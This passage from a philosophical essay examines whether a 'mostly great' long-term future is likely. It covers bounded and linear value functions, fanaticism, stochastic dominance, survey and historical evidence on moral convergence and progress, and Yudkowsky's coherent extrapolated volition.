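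Another footnote there considers whether classical utilitarianism might not be linear in practice. A utilitarian civilisation might use its resources to seek a chance of creating infinite value. It would try the most promising method first, so each further galaxy would raise the chance by less. Returns might also diminish if the civilisation sought deals with beings who were simulating our universe, or engaged in acausal trade, in which distant civilisations cooperate by predicting each other without contact. MacAskill leaves these ideas open but doubts that they make the target any larger, because the civilisation might need fewer galaxies but would have to devote them to some very unusual project.

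### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Putting a ceiling on value looks like a direct cure for fanaticism, since no prize can then be astronomically large. A simple function shows how one works:

v(x) = x / (x + 1),

where x is the amount of good in the universe, measured in common-sense utopias. One utopia gives 0.5, nine give 0.9, and no number gives more than 1. If humanity were the only source of value anywhere, a civilisation spanning nine star systems would be near-best.

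But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on leading cosmological theories the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite. Vast numbers of other civilisations then probably exist, most of them too far away for us ever to see. If the ceiling on value applies to the whole universe, the value these civilisations create already counts towards it, and humanity can add only a little more. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so value is in practice linear in what humanity adds.

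How short the piece must be is easy to calculate. Let X be the value that exists elsewhere and M the most that humanity could add. If humanity adds only half of M, it achieves

½ × (X + M + 1) / (X + M/2 + 1)

of the gain that it would get from adding all of M. With nothing elsewhere and M at 10²² utopias, this is almost exactly 1, so wasting half the universe costs nothing. If X equals M, it is two-thirds. If X is a hundred times M, it is 50.2%, and the ceiling has practically no effect on humanity's choices. A single common-sense utopia is back to a score of about 10⁻²², and the gamble on a 0.001% chance is again vastly better. The ceiling has made the view as fussy as a linear one and hasn't cured its fanaticism.

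The size of the universe has a similar effect on some views without a ceiling. Tarsney, in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, considers theories on which the value of a world isn't a simple sum, including average utilitarianism, variable-value views and egalitarian views. He argues that the astronomical scale of the future can matter a great deal even on theories like these. Take the average view. If N people exist elsewhere with average wellbeing a, and humanity adds n people with average wellbeing w, the overall average changes by

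n(w − a) / (N + n).

When N is far larger than n, this is proportional to n(w − a). Adding twice as many people with the same wellbeing then makes twice the difference, as it would on a critical-level view with the level set at a.

On the variable-value view, the smallest of the three populations compared earlier was the best. But if there is also an enormous population elsewhere with an average wellbeing of 5, the scores from smallest to largest become 0.06, 1 and −20, the same as on the critical-level view, and the middle population is the best. Somebody who holds a variable-value view because she doesn't care much about how many people there are may therefore have to care about it.

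This argument rests on guesses about life that nobody has observed. If intelligent life is so rare that humanity is alone in a finite universe, a ceiling on total value works as intended. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many good lives elsewhere, the total is already at the ceiling and nothing humanity does can raise it, so the view would offer no guidance. The view gives linear guidance only if the universe contains a large but finite amount of value, or if we have a theory of how to compare infinite worlds.

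### A ceiling on what humanity adds

A ceiling can instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. It must be low enough for humanity to approach, since a very high ceiling would have no more effect than a ceiling on the whole universe. With v(x) = x/(x + 1) and x now measuring only humanity's contribution, an ideal Milky Way scores almost 1, compared with one 20-billionth on a linear view. Fat tails no longer matter much either, because a civilisation that used every reachable star a millionth as well as possible would still produce 10¹⁶ utopias' worth of good and score almost 1.

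So far these futures contain nothing bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of dealing with bads such as suffering. We can apply the function to the goods and bads separately and then subtract, which gives v(g) − v(b) for g units of good and b units of bad. Or we can subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the function to the balance, which gives v(g − b). A negative balance scores the negative of what the same-sized positive balance would, so a balance of −1 scores −0.5.

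| Units of good | Units of bad | Counted separately | Netted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Vast | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Vast | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Vast | 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The methods disagree about whether ten units of good with one of bad are better than five units of pure good, and they disagree far more about large civilisations. If we count goods and bads separately, goods can never contribute more than 1, so two units of bad remove two-thirds of the value of any future, however large. The same two units make almost no difference to a large future if we subtract bads from goods first.

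Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural, but it makes the target very small. The value of a civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars falls to 0.5 if one part in 10²² of what it produces is bad. If a second of suffering is as bad as a second of normal life is good, that allows a star system with a hundred billion inhabitants about 0.03 seconds of suffering per century in total. A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition compares this to the world spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent of its $400 trillion on bad things. The correct figure is about four millionths of a cent, which is still tiny.

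This calculation assumes a civilisation that has spread everywhere. If its size can vary instead, and a fixed fraction f of whatever it produces is bad, then with the same function the best size is 1/√f utopias, and the score at that size is (1 − √f)/(1 + √f). If one part in ten thousand is bad, the best size is a hundred utopias, which scores 0.98. The score stays above a half at any size from just over one utopia to just under ten thousand.

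Under separate counting, an imperfect civilisation can therefore do well only if it stays small. Whether the target is narrow depends on whether people would stop after settling a few thousand stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect widespread settlement, and stopping early would take a deliberate agreement, enforced for a very long time. People are still unlikely to reach a good future by accident, but it would require restraint, which is a more familiar goal than a universe without pain.

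The target is smaller still if the worst futures are much further below extinction than the best are above it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that badness has any floor. With the function above, a world with 999 units of bad and nothing good scores −0.999. Adding a hundredth of a unit of good raises the score by about 0.01, while adding any amount of suffering lowers it by at most 0.001. So adding both would count as an improvement, which seems plainly wrong. If badness has no floor, counting good and bad separately gives v(g) − b, and a single unit of bad cancels any amount of good. A small civilisation can still do well. If one part in ten thousand is bad, the best size is 99 utopias, which again scores 0.98.

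### Netting and the tipping problem

Subtracting bads from goods, with a low ceiling on value, is the only combination that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider easygoing. The next table compares it with counting goods and bads separately and with a linear view. The scores in the table weight bads and goods equally, and the larger ones are rounded. They are based on the assumption that the first three futures contain nothing bad.

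| Future | Linear | Low ceiling, counted separately | Low ceiling, netted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An ideal Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Every reachable star, used 1% as well as possible | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Every reachable star, one part in a billion bad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every reachable star, 51% good and 49% bad | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that netting lets a tiny change greatly alter a future's score. A future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them would be exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the balance to +1 and the score from 0 to 0.5. They find it strange that one star could matter so much beside millions of galaxies.

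A defender can reply that such cases almost never arise. When goods and bads each fill millions of galaxies, the balance would have to fall within a few star systems of zero, and any realistic future would be much further from zero than that. The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. A universe in which almost half of everything is bad counts as near-best, and so does one with no suffering at all. The same is true of every large civilisation whose goods clearly exceed its bads, so this problem isn't confined to rare cases. On this view, large futures do divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, as Bostrom suggested, but only because the function depends almost entirely on whether the balance is positive or negative.

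Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that without a floor, the most plausible easygoing view may favour extinction. If badness is unlimited and the ceiling on goods is low, a one-in-10²⁰ chance of a future with a balance of −10²² lowers the expected score by 100, which is a hundred times what a certain best feasible future would add. Separate counting without a floor has the same problem, and more severely. It would give the future with one part in a billion bad a score of about −10¹³, while netting still gives it 1. Counting separately therefore doesn't help anyone who rejects netting because it might favour extinction.

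### Why a ceiling on humanity's contribution can favour a worse universe

Both ways of counting apply the ceiling to the value humanity adds, and this can conflict with a basic principle about risk. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone would deny that the dominant prospect is better, because it gives us at least as good a chance of meeting any standard we set.

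The next table shows three equally likely cases that differ in how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. Humanity happens to do well where there is little value elsewhere and badly where there is more.

| Universe without humanity | What humanity adds | Universe with humanity | Bounded score of what humanity adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | +0.9 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.68 |

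The bounded scores average 0.09, so the view ranks humanity's survival above its extinction. But without humanity the universe is worth 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and with humanity it is worth −0.1, 0.9 or 1.9, so extinction stochastically dominates survival. The view ranks survival higher because the curve discounts the large loss more heavily than the two small gains.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines the same fault in individual people. A benevolent person wants the world to be better, which is not quite the same as wanting to make a difference to it. In one of their examples, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who cared about the difference he made would hope for the severe landslide. Greaves and colleagues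 argue that if such a person is also risk-averse about the difference he makes, his choices can violate stochastic dominance. They conclude that these preferences can't be expressions of benevolence, but they don't claim that the preferences are always immoral.

They also warn that many people with such preferences can undermine their shared goal. For example, a million civilisations might each choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and an even chance of three utopias or nothing. With the bounded function, the guarantee scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so every civilisation chooses the guarantee and together they produce a million utopias. If they had all gambled independently, they would almost certainly have produced about one and a half million.

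The forum post *Better difference-making views* presents the opposing argument. It is about choices by individuals and charities, but its reasoning also applies here. Someone who cares about differences may consider them case by case. In the table above, humanity makes the universe better in two cases out of three, and she may not be swayed by the fact that the totals look worse when we ignore which case each belongs to.

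The post also proposes a repair, which is to sort each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and pair them in that order before measuring the differences. In the table, every difference becomes −0.1, and extinction correctly comes out ahead. But humanity's score now depends on how much value there is elsewhere, which the ceiling on its own contribution was supposed to make irrelevant. The post also suggests a curve that flattens for losses as well as gains, but the function in the table already has that shape and still violates dominance.

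### The case for a low ceiling

An easygoing bounded view is attractive mainly because it matches what most people think about particular futures. They care whether there are more happy people, but they doubt that a second galaxy of them could be as important as the first, or that either is worth risking a common-sense utopia for. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a further reason to accept a low ceiling on value, since most of their goals, such as health, time with friends and a future for their grandchildren, need only a tiny share of one solar system's resources.

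Value might level off because variety is limited. If a second life exactly like the first adds little, a civilisation could run out of worthwhile new lives, and further galaxies would hold only repeats. Whether this gives a low ceiling depends on how similar two lives must be to count as repeats. A thousand independent yes-or-no differences allow about 10³⁰¹ distinct lives, far more than the reachable universe could support. We could put the ceiling near what a single solar system can support only if we treated lives as repeats even when they differed in most of the ways that matter to the people living them.

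Without such an explanation, the position of the ceiling looks arbitrary. It is hard to say why ten utopias should be nearly as good as the universe allows when three are not, and any answer seems to be chosen to fit the judgment about common-sense utopia. Linear views have the advantage of having no such number to justify, but their implications for gambles count against them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right, partly because they occupy only "a narrow slice of all possible views". But the number of views of each type is a poor guide to how probable that type is. Someone who can't accept fanaticism has a reason to reject linear views and, if the universe is large, ceilings on its total value. If she also can't believe that a fraction of a second of pain per century could spoil a whole star system, she has a reason to reject separate counting,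 at least for large civilisations. That leaves netting under a low ceiling, and she may decide she can accept what this view implies about the half-bad universe.

Her estimate would then change almost completely. On a linear view with fat-tailed value, hardly any future is mostly great unless people aim for it, whereas with netting, almost any large civilisation that does clearly more good than harm has a mostly great future. If she gave netting 20% credence, her average fraction of mostly great futures would be close to 20%, even if the fraction were nearly zero on every other view she took seriously. This assumes that averaging by credence is the right way to weigh moral views against each other.

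## Reading the evidence on moral agreement and moral progress

Even if only a few futures are mostly great, people could reach one by aiming for it. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give this example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they ask how likely people are to aim for a mostly great future. The most hopeful possibility is broad convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Even a global dictator might then bring about a mostly great future, because she would work out what was best and do it.

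People who expect broad convergence often point to existing moral agreement and past moral progress. Historians can trace moral change over centuries, but researchers have asked people in many countries the same survey questions for only about forty years.

### Four decades of survey answers

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults around the world since 1981. Its researchers place countries on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), traditional societies defer to authority, stress the ties between parents and children, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and a society's position on it depends largely on how freely people plan their lives without regard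 to family obligations.

As populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, later generations tend to move towards the secular and self-expressive ends of these axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity as in the middle of "an emancipatory moral progression". *Emancipating Sexuality*, which draws on 81 to 93 societies, also reports a rise in emancipative values, which put individual freedom ahead of obedience to the group. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that the unwritten rules of daily life have loosened too.

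Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured whether countries' values moved closer together or further apart over time. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022, and kept 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave.

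The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most on those about individual freedom and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. The change across all 40 questions was much smaller. A country's average distance from the global median rose by about 0.003 per wave, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.

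The survey came to include a wider range of countries, which could have produced a false trend, so Jackson and Medvedev also looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values in these countries diverged between the 1990s and 2000s, with no significant change in divergence after that. The divergence was mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but neighbouring countries became more alike.

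### Moving the same way and drifting apart

Values can shift in the same direction in every country while the countries move further apart, because some shift faster than others. The next table gives four of Jackson and Medvedev's comparisons. The figures are either percentages of respondents or average ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The first two rows compare each country's first and last surveys, and the others cover 2000 to about 2020.

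| Question | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia 45, Pakistan 10 | Australia 74, Pakistan 15 | 35, then 59 |
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia 39, Pakistan 32 | Australia 18, Pakistan 49 | 7, then 31 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada 49, Hong Kong 29 | Canada 74, Hong Kong 44 | 20, then 30 |
| Is responsibility an important quality in children? | Canada 53, Hong Kong 19 | Canada 47, Hong Kong 52 | 34, then 5 |

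On divorce and homosexuality, both places became more permissive, but the gap between them widened. On obedience, Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions. Jackson and Medvedev mention the last row while explaining how Canada and Hong Kong have diverged, but the two ended up much closer together on that question.

A widening gap might also be temporary. Suppose support for some freedom in one country rises from 27% to 73% over forty years, then to 95% over the next forty. A second country follows the same path forty years behind, rising from 5% to 27% and then to 73%. The gap between them grows from 22 points to 46, then shrinks back to 22. Anyone who surveyed only the first forty years would wrongly conclude that the countries were diverging permanently. The slower divergence since the 2000s fits this pattern.

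Canada and Hong Kong don't fit the simplest version of this story, in which values follow wealth. Income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, but the gap between their attitudes to homosexuality grew by half. Values may take a generation or more to catch up with wealth, or wealth may strengthen different traditions in different places. Jackson and Medvedev raise both possibilities when they discuss why rich Gulf states have stayed religious, and forty years of data aren't enough to tell which is right.

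Either way, the questions are about the wrong things for our purpose. Someone's opinion of divorce is very weak evidence of how many people she thinks there should be or what rights she would give to digital minds.

### Why today's agreement is weak evidence

One reason for optimism is that almost everyone values certain goods, such as health, wealth and freedom. Another is that many apparent moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society, and better information could settle their disagreement. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, so today's disagreements would probably be resolved too if everyone were rational and fully informed.

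But people with very different ultimate goals would all want health and money, since these are useful for almost anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people with different values who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists start with curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty. Further down, the lists diverge, and at some point pursuing one person's best future rules out the other's. Agreement on the first few items shows that the two people can share plenty of work before that point, but not that they agree on the later items.

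It is hard to say how many disputes are really about facts. Countries' views on euthanasia diverged over four decades, even as it became far easier to learn what was happening elsewhere. That is slight evidence against the idea that information alone leads people to agree, though people in different countries may have trusted different sources.

Pressure also produces some agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year, after a long US government campaign against the practice, its president announced a revelation that forbade it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Britain pushed many countries into giving up the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. In milder cases, people with odd moral views find it harder to trade or make friends, so they keep quiet, and their children may never hear those views. *Moral Disagreement and Arational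 Convergence* makes this kind of objection to Smith. If views can converge without good reasoning, a realist needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons.

Conformity can spread good values as well as bad ones, and a forced change may last because people see that life is better afterwards. But agreement that depends on pressure could disappear when the pressure does, for example if groups no longer needed to trade with each other.

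Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two walkers who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose. If their headings differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart at that point, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people's moral views could be close now and still diverge with more reflection. Advanced technology could widen the differences further, because people might redesign their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different characters.

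The analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers to the same place. If they were all walking downhill into one valley, they would end up together whichever way they set off. Reflection might pull people's moral views together in the same way. That their views are close now is no evidence either way, since they would be close now whether or not reflection had this effect.

### Judging progress by the values it produced

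We judge the abolition of slavery and the spread of votes for women by modern values, which the same history produced. This weakens them as evidence, although they seem like better evidence than agreement alone because they are changes for the better. If that history had gone differently, people would still have seen it as progress towards their own opinions. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

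They also show that the record looks different to a total utilitarian. Families have become much smaller. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would have more than a billion people today, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. Prisons have grown enormously, and excessive caution has held back nuclear power and new medicines. A utilitarian could dispute any of these examples, but together they make it harder to see the last two centuries as steady improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that moral decline is easy to overlook, since anyone who points it out has to defend a view that is now unpopular or taboo.

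We can still be confident that abolition was progress, because nearly every current moral view condemns slavery. But it doesn't follow that whatever drove the change will keep producing improvements. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value.

### Slavery and factory farming

Past wrongs suggest that improvement depended partly on the victims' ability to resist. During the American Civil War, many enslaved people escaped from their owners, which weakened the South. Later movements for civil rights, votes for women and independence from empires also relied on people who could speak, strike and organise for themselves. But the moral argument against slavery was already old when abolitionists began to win. Their campaigns grew stronger when wage labour offered a workable alternative, and Britain then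 put pressure on countries that resisted abolition.

Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they accounted for the slaughter of more than 70 billion land animals a year, including about 200 million chickens a day. The worst of this happened in the same century that racial segregation, colonial rule and the exclusion of women lost most of their support. Whatever improved the treatment of people did not do the same for farmed animals, which cannot organise to demand better treatment.

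The contrast isn't perfect. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) discusses the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's observation that concern for animals has grown around the world, although no animal campaigned for it. People can evidently come to care about beings who make no demands. So far, though, the number of animals killed has grown too. Concern for animals may resemble early opposition to slavery, which existed long before it had much effect.

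Most of the errors that could persist in a rich civilisation resemble the case of the chickens. People who never come into existence can't complain that a population is too small. Designers could make digital minds that enjoy servitude, and "happiness machines" would not resent their lack of autonomy. Ownership of space is a partial exception, because anyone alive who was left without a share could protest, but later generations could not.

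### Huemer's argument from liberalisation

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers the strongest reply to these doubts, arguing that moral progress is evidence that people can discover moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he defines liberalism broadly, as recognising people's moral equality, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Murder in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery was once common and is now illegal in every country. There were no genuine democracies in 1800, but by the time he wrote, about half the world's countries were democracies.

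Huemer thinks these changes are too systematic to be accidental, because they concern many different issues and have continued in the same direction for centuries across almost the whole world. He rejects a genetic explanation, since no gene for racism vanished from the American population in the 1960s. Saying that culture changed doesn't explain why it changed in this direction. Economics might explain the end of slavery, but we would need other explanations for votes for women, the decline of torture and the loss of enthusiasm for war, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these separate causes all moved societies in the same direction. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is true and people have slowly been discovering this.

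Huemer's account of how they find out doesn't require anyone to be especially wise. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than others and notice some of its errors, though they rarely see far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer expects such reformers to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little. The next generation starts from there, and in time people who had accepted Locke's view could see that toleration should cover atheists too.

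This also lets him answer the worry that we judge the past by values we inherited. Most of us believe that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts in our society say so, and trusting experts would have misled people in most earlier societies. We still count as knowing the Earth's age, because science is reliable here. If moral reform is also reliable, we can trust the values it gave us. The comparison shows that inherited beliefs can be knowledge, but the critics dispute that moral reform is reliable, and they have no similar doubt about geology.

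Cofnas offers a rival explanation, which is that most people dislike being dominated, so majorities push for more equal treatment when they can. On his account, hunter-gatherers overthrew their tyrannical leaders long ago, farming brought hierarchy back, and people have been gradually escaping it since. As societies grow safer, their members become more sensitive to violence and more empathetic, which leads to further reform. Neither self-interest nor empathy is a way of detecting moral truth. Someone who thinks moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest could accept this history and still call it a discovery, but it would be a discovery about how to treat people who are able to resist.

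The changes Huemer lists were also less independent than his argument needs. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's arguments, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected them all. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that rising wealth explains the pattern better than moral learning does. He also doubts that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago, so history may show change without convergence. Jackson and Medvedev's results are a problem for both Huemer and Hanson. Hanson's explanation would lead us to expect wealth to have the same effect everywhere, but it has not, and the largest recent divergence is on the freedoms where Huemer expects agreement. Huemer can reply that he predicted convergence over centuries, and that forty years is too short to test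 this.

The strength of his argument depends on how much better the truth of liberalism predicts the trend than rival explanations do. Cofnas thinks they predict nearly the same thing. Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that moral change tracks the truth, and decides that the trend is twice as likely if it does as it would be otherwise. Her confidence should rise to about 46%, a real but modest increase.

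Progress doesn't have to depend on realism, either. The book *Moral Teleology* argues that cultural evolution has a moderate tendency towards moral improvement, and rejects realist explanations of it. People also dislike being inconsistent. A dog owner who is horrified by dog fighting may find it hard to say why factory farming is any better. This pressure doesn't require the victims to speak, so it could help beings that protest movements would miss. But the dog owner could also become consistent by caring less about dogs.

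### Putting the evidence into an estimate

The record supports confidence about some kinds of error much more than others, so anyone making an estimate should consider them separately. In the earlier example, a society that picked at random among three options on each of four issues had a 1 in 81 chance of getting them all right. Suppose the familiar kind of moral progress gives a 90% chance of the right answer on the ownership of space, the one issue where people can protest, and leaves the other three to luck. The chance of getting all four right is then 0.9 × (1/3)³, or about 3%. If progress worked as well on every issue, the chance would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

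Someone who gave 80% credence to the first possibility and 20% to the second would arrive at about 16%. As in Shulman's argument, most of that would come from the possibility she thinks unlikely. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that more examples of oppressed groups winning their rights would barely affect her answer, while evidence that people correct wrongs nobody complains about could change it a great deal.

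She should also ask whether moral progress will come in time. In Huemer's account, reformers move a society one step per generation, and he thinks it may take centuries to get from horrific values to decent ones. If the first settlers claim most of the reachable stars within decades, progress that slow would come too late to affect how they divide the stars, even if it were perfectly reliable. But opinions can also change quickly. Canadians' average rating of homosexuality rose by 25 points in twenty years. Because such quick change is possible, it is unsafe to assume that future people will share today's moral blind spots or keep today's best convictions.

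Factory farming may provide better evidence within a few decades. If it ends because meat substitutes become cheaper, their role would resemble that of wage labour in ending slavery, and would provide little evidence about issues where doing the right thing still requires sacrifice. If people give up factory farming while it is still the cheapest way to produce meat, the estimator would have a good reason to raise her 20% estimate.

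## Judging whether reflection would bring values together

Whether values would broadly converge depends on what people would value after far more thought, with better information and perhaps with help from AI systems that reason better than any human. Nobody can test this yet, and history and surveys show only what people came to value under social pressure and with little reflection. The arguments therefore come mostly from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true.

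### Agreeing, being right and caring enough

Moral convergence has to meet three conditions before it can produce a mostly great future. It must be widespread, so that most people with power hold the same moral view. The shared view must be accurate, so uniting the world behind a false religion would not be enough. It must also motivate people to act, because agreeing that everyone ought to give away most of their money would change nothing if nobody did it.

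The motivation also has to be of a particular kind, which Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains with an example. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, she wants to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good de dicto. If she would keep helping the poor anyway, she wants a particular thing that she thinks is good, which they call wanting the good de re.

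There is nothing wrong with caring about particular things. Michael Smith has argued that a good person cares directly about her friends and about honesty, and that someone who cared about them only because morality required it would be making a fetish of morality. But nobody yet knows what the best future contains, and people who care only about today's causes have no reason to keep trying to find out, or to change their aims if somebody else does.

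Many people are more optimistic than this suggests. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe conversations with people who expect broad convergence even though they doubt that there are objective moral truths.

### What better information and reasoning could settle

The case for convergence starts with mistakes that almost anyone would want to correct. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, adds harder cases. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets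 until she has the ones she started with. Cindy wants to raise average wellbeing but would switch to total wellbeing if she knew what her theory implied. Denny would rather buy a grand piano than pay for malaria prevention, though he would choose differently if he vividly imagined the lives he could save.

Idealisation means working out what people like these would value if they had full information and reflected for a long time. If most moral disputes rest on mistakes of fact or logic, idealisation should bring people's values closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make idealisation much easier. Each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different point. Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it. If he is right, slow progress in ethics may be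 better evidence that human brains are limited than that the questions have no answers.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different reason for hope in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the best versions of three rival traditions recommend the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared the three to climbers on different sides of one mountain. But to apply the rule consequentialist test, we must know which outcomes are best, so people could all accept Parfit's combined theory and still disagree about how many people there should be. Parfit worked on that question for decades without finding a theory that satisfied him.

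Good advice also has no effect on people who don't want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. A committed environmentalist might ask an AI system how to protect the most wilderness and never ask whether wilderness is what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying her partner a birthday present. She may suspect that after years of earnest reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

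An adviser could try to explain the reasons, but that may not work either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them now, unless they already want to defer to their reflective self. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today don't want to. Some would find the idea confusing, some would expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, and others would regard their reflective selves as alien.

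### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for idealising the values of all humanity is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he intended as the first goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

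Each condition has a purpose. Fred needs to know more to find his diamond. Becoming the people we wish we were removes desires we reject in ourselves. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also longs to be free of hatred, the extrapolation leaves out the murder. The prediction has people grow up together because they influence each other, and a forecast of what each would conclude alone would leave out much of what makes them kinder.

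Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide. It may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be something the person could not understand as she is now ("distance"). In his first draft of the rules for the AI, strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could block a weak, muddled one among 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to let anyone destroy it.

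None of this means that people would agree. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. He left open whether different starting definitions of volition would lead to the same endpoint or to several stable ones. If people's wishes were too chaotic, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice, and that the other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent beings and torture them.

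A process that acts only where people's wishes agree might end disease and prevent wars but do nothing about population size or the standing of digital minds, where agreement is most doubtful. Yudkowsky's later blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as overlaying all the states of mind that humans might reach through reflection and finding what has the most coherent support among them. How much support there is depends on how similar those states are.

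*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to doubt that reflection would bring values together. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, could end up empty. The hunter-gatherer might come to share this curiosity if the extrapolation taught him mathematics, but then whoever decided what he should learn would have partly shaped his new wish.

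### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It makes agreement in moral belief more likely, because people who reason well about a real subject tend to reach similar answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it also makes people less likely to be motivated to act on those beliefs, because a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people want could be very different from what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the correct moral view would strike most people as very strange.

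The effect of reflection depends on how moral beliefs affect behaviour. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think that someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care. Internalism looks better for convergence, but if it is true, people have a reason to avoid learning moral truths that would oblige them to give up things they love. Moorhouse and MacAskill see something like this when people are reluctant to hear about their duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people may learn the truth without hesitation and carry on as before, like those who accept that they should give to charity but don't.

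Internalism might not help much even if people did learn the moral truth, since it implies only that they would have some motivation to act on it. A ruler could have some motivation to follow the correct moral view and still care more about her own monuments.

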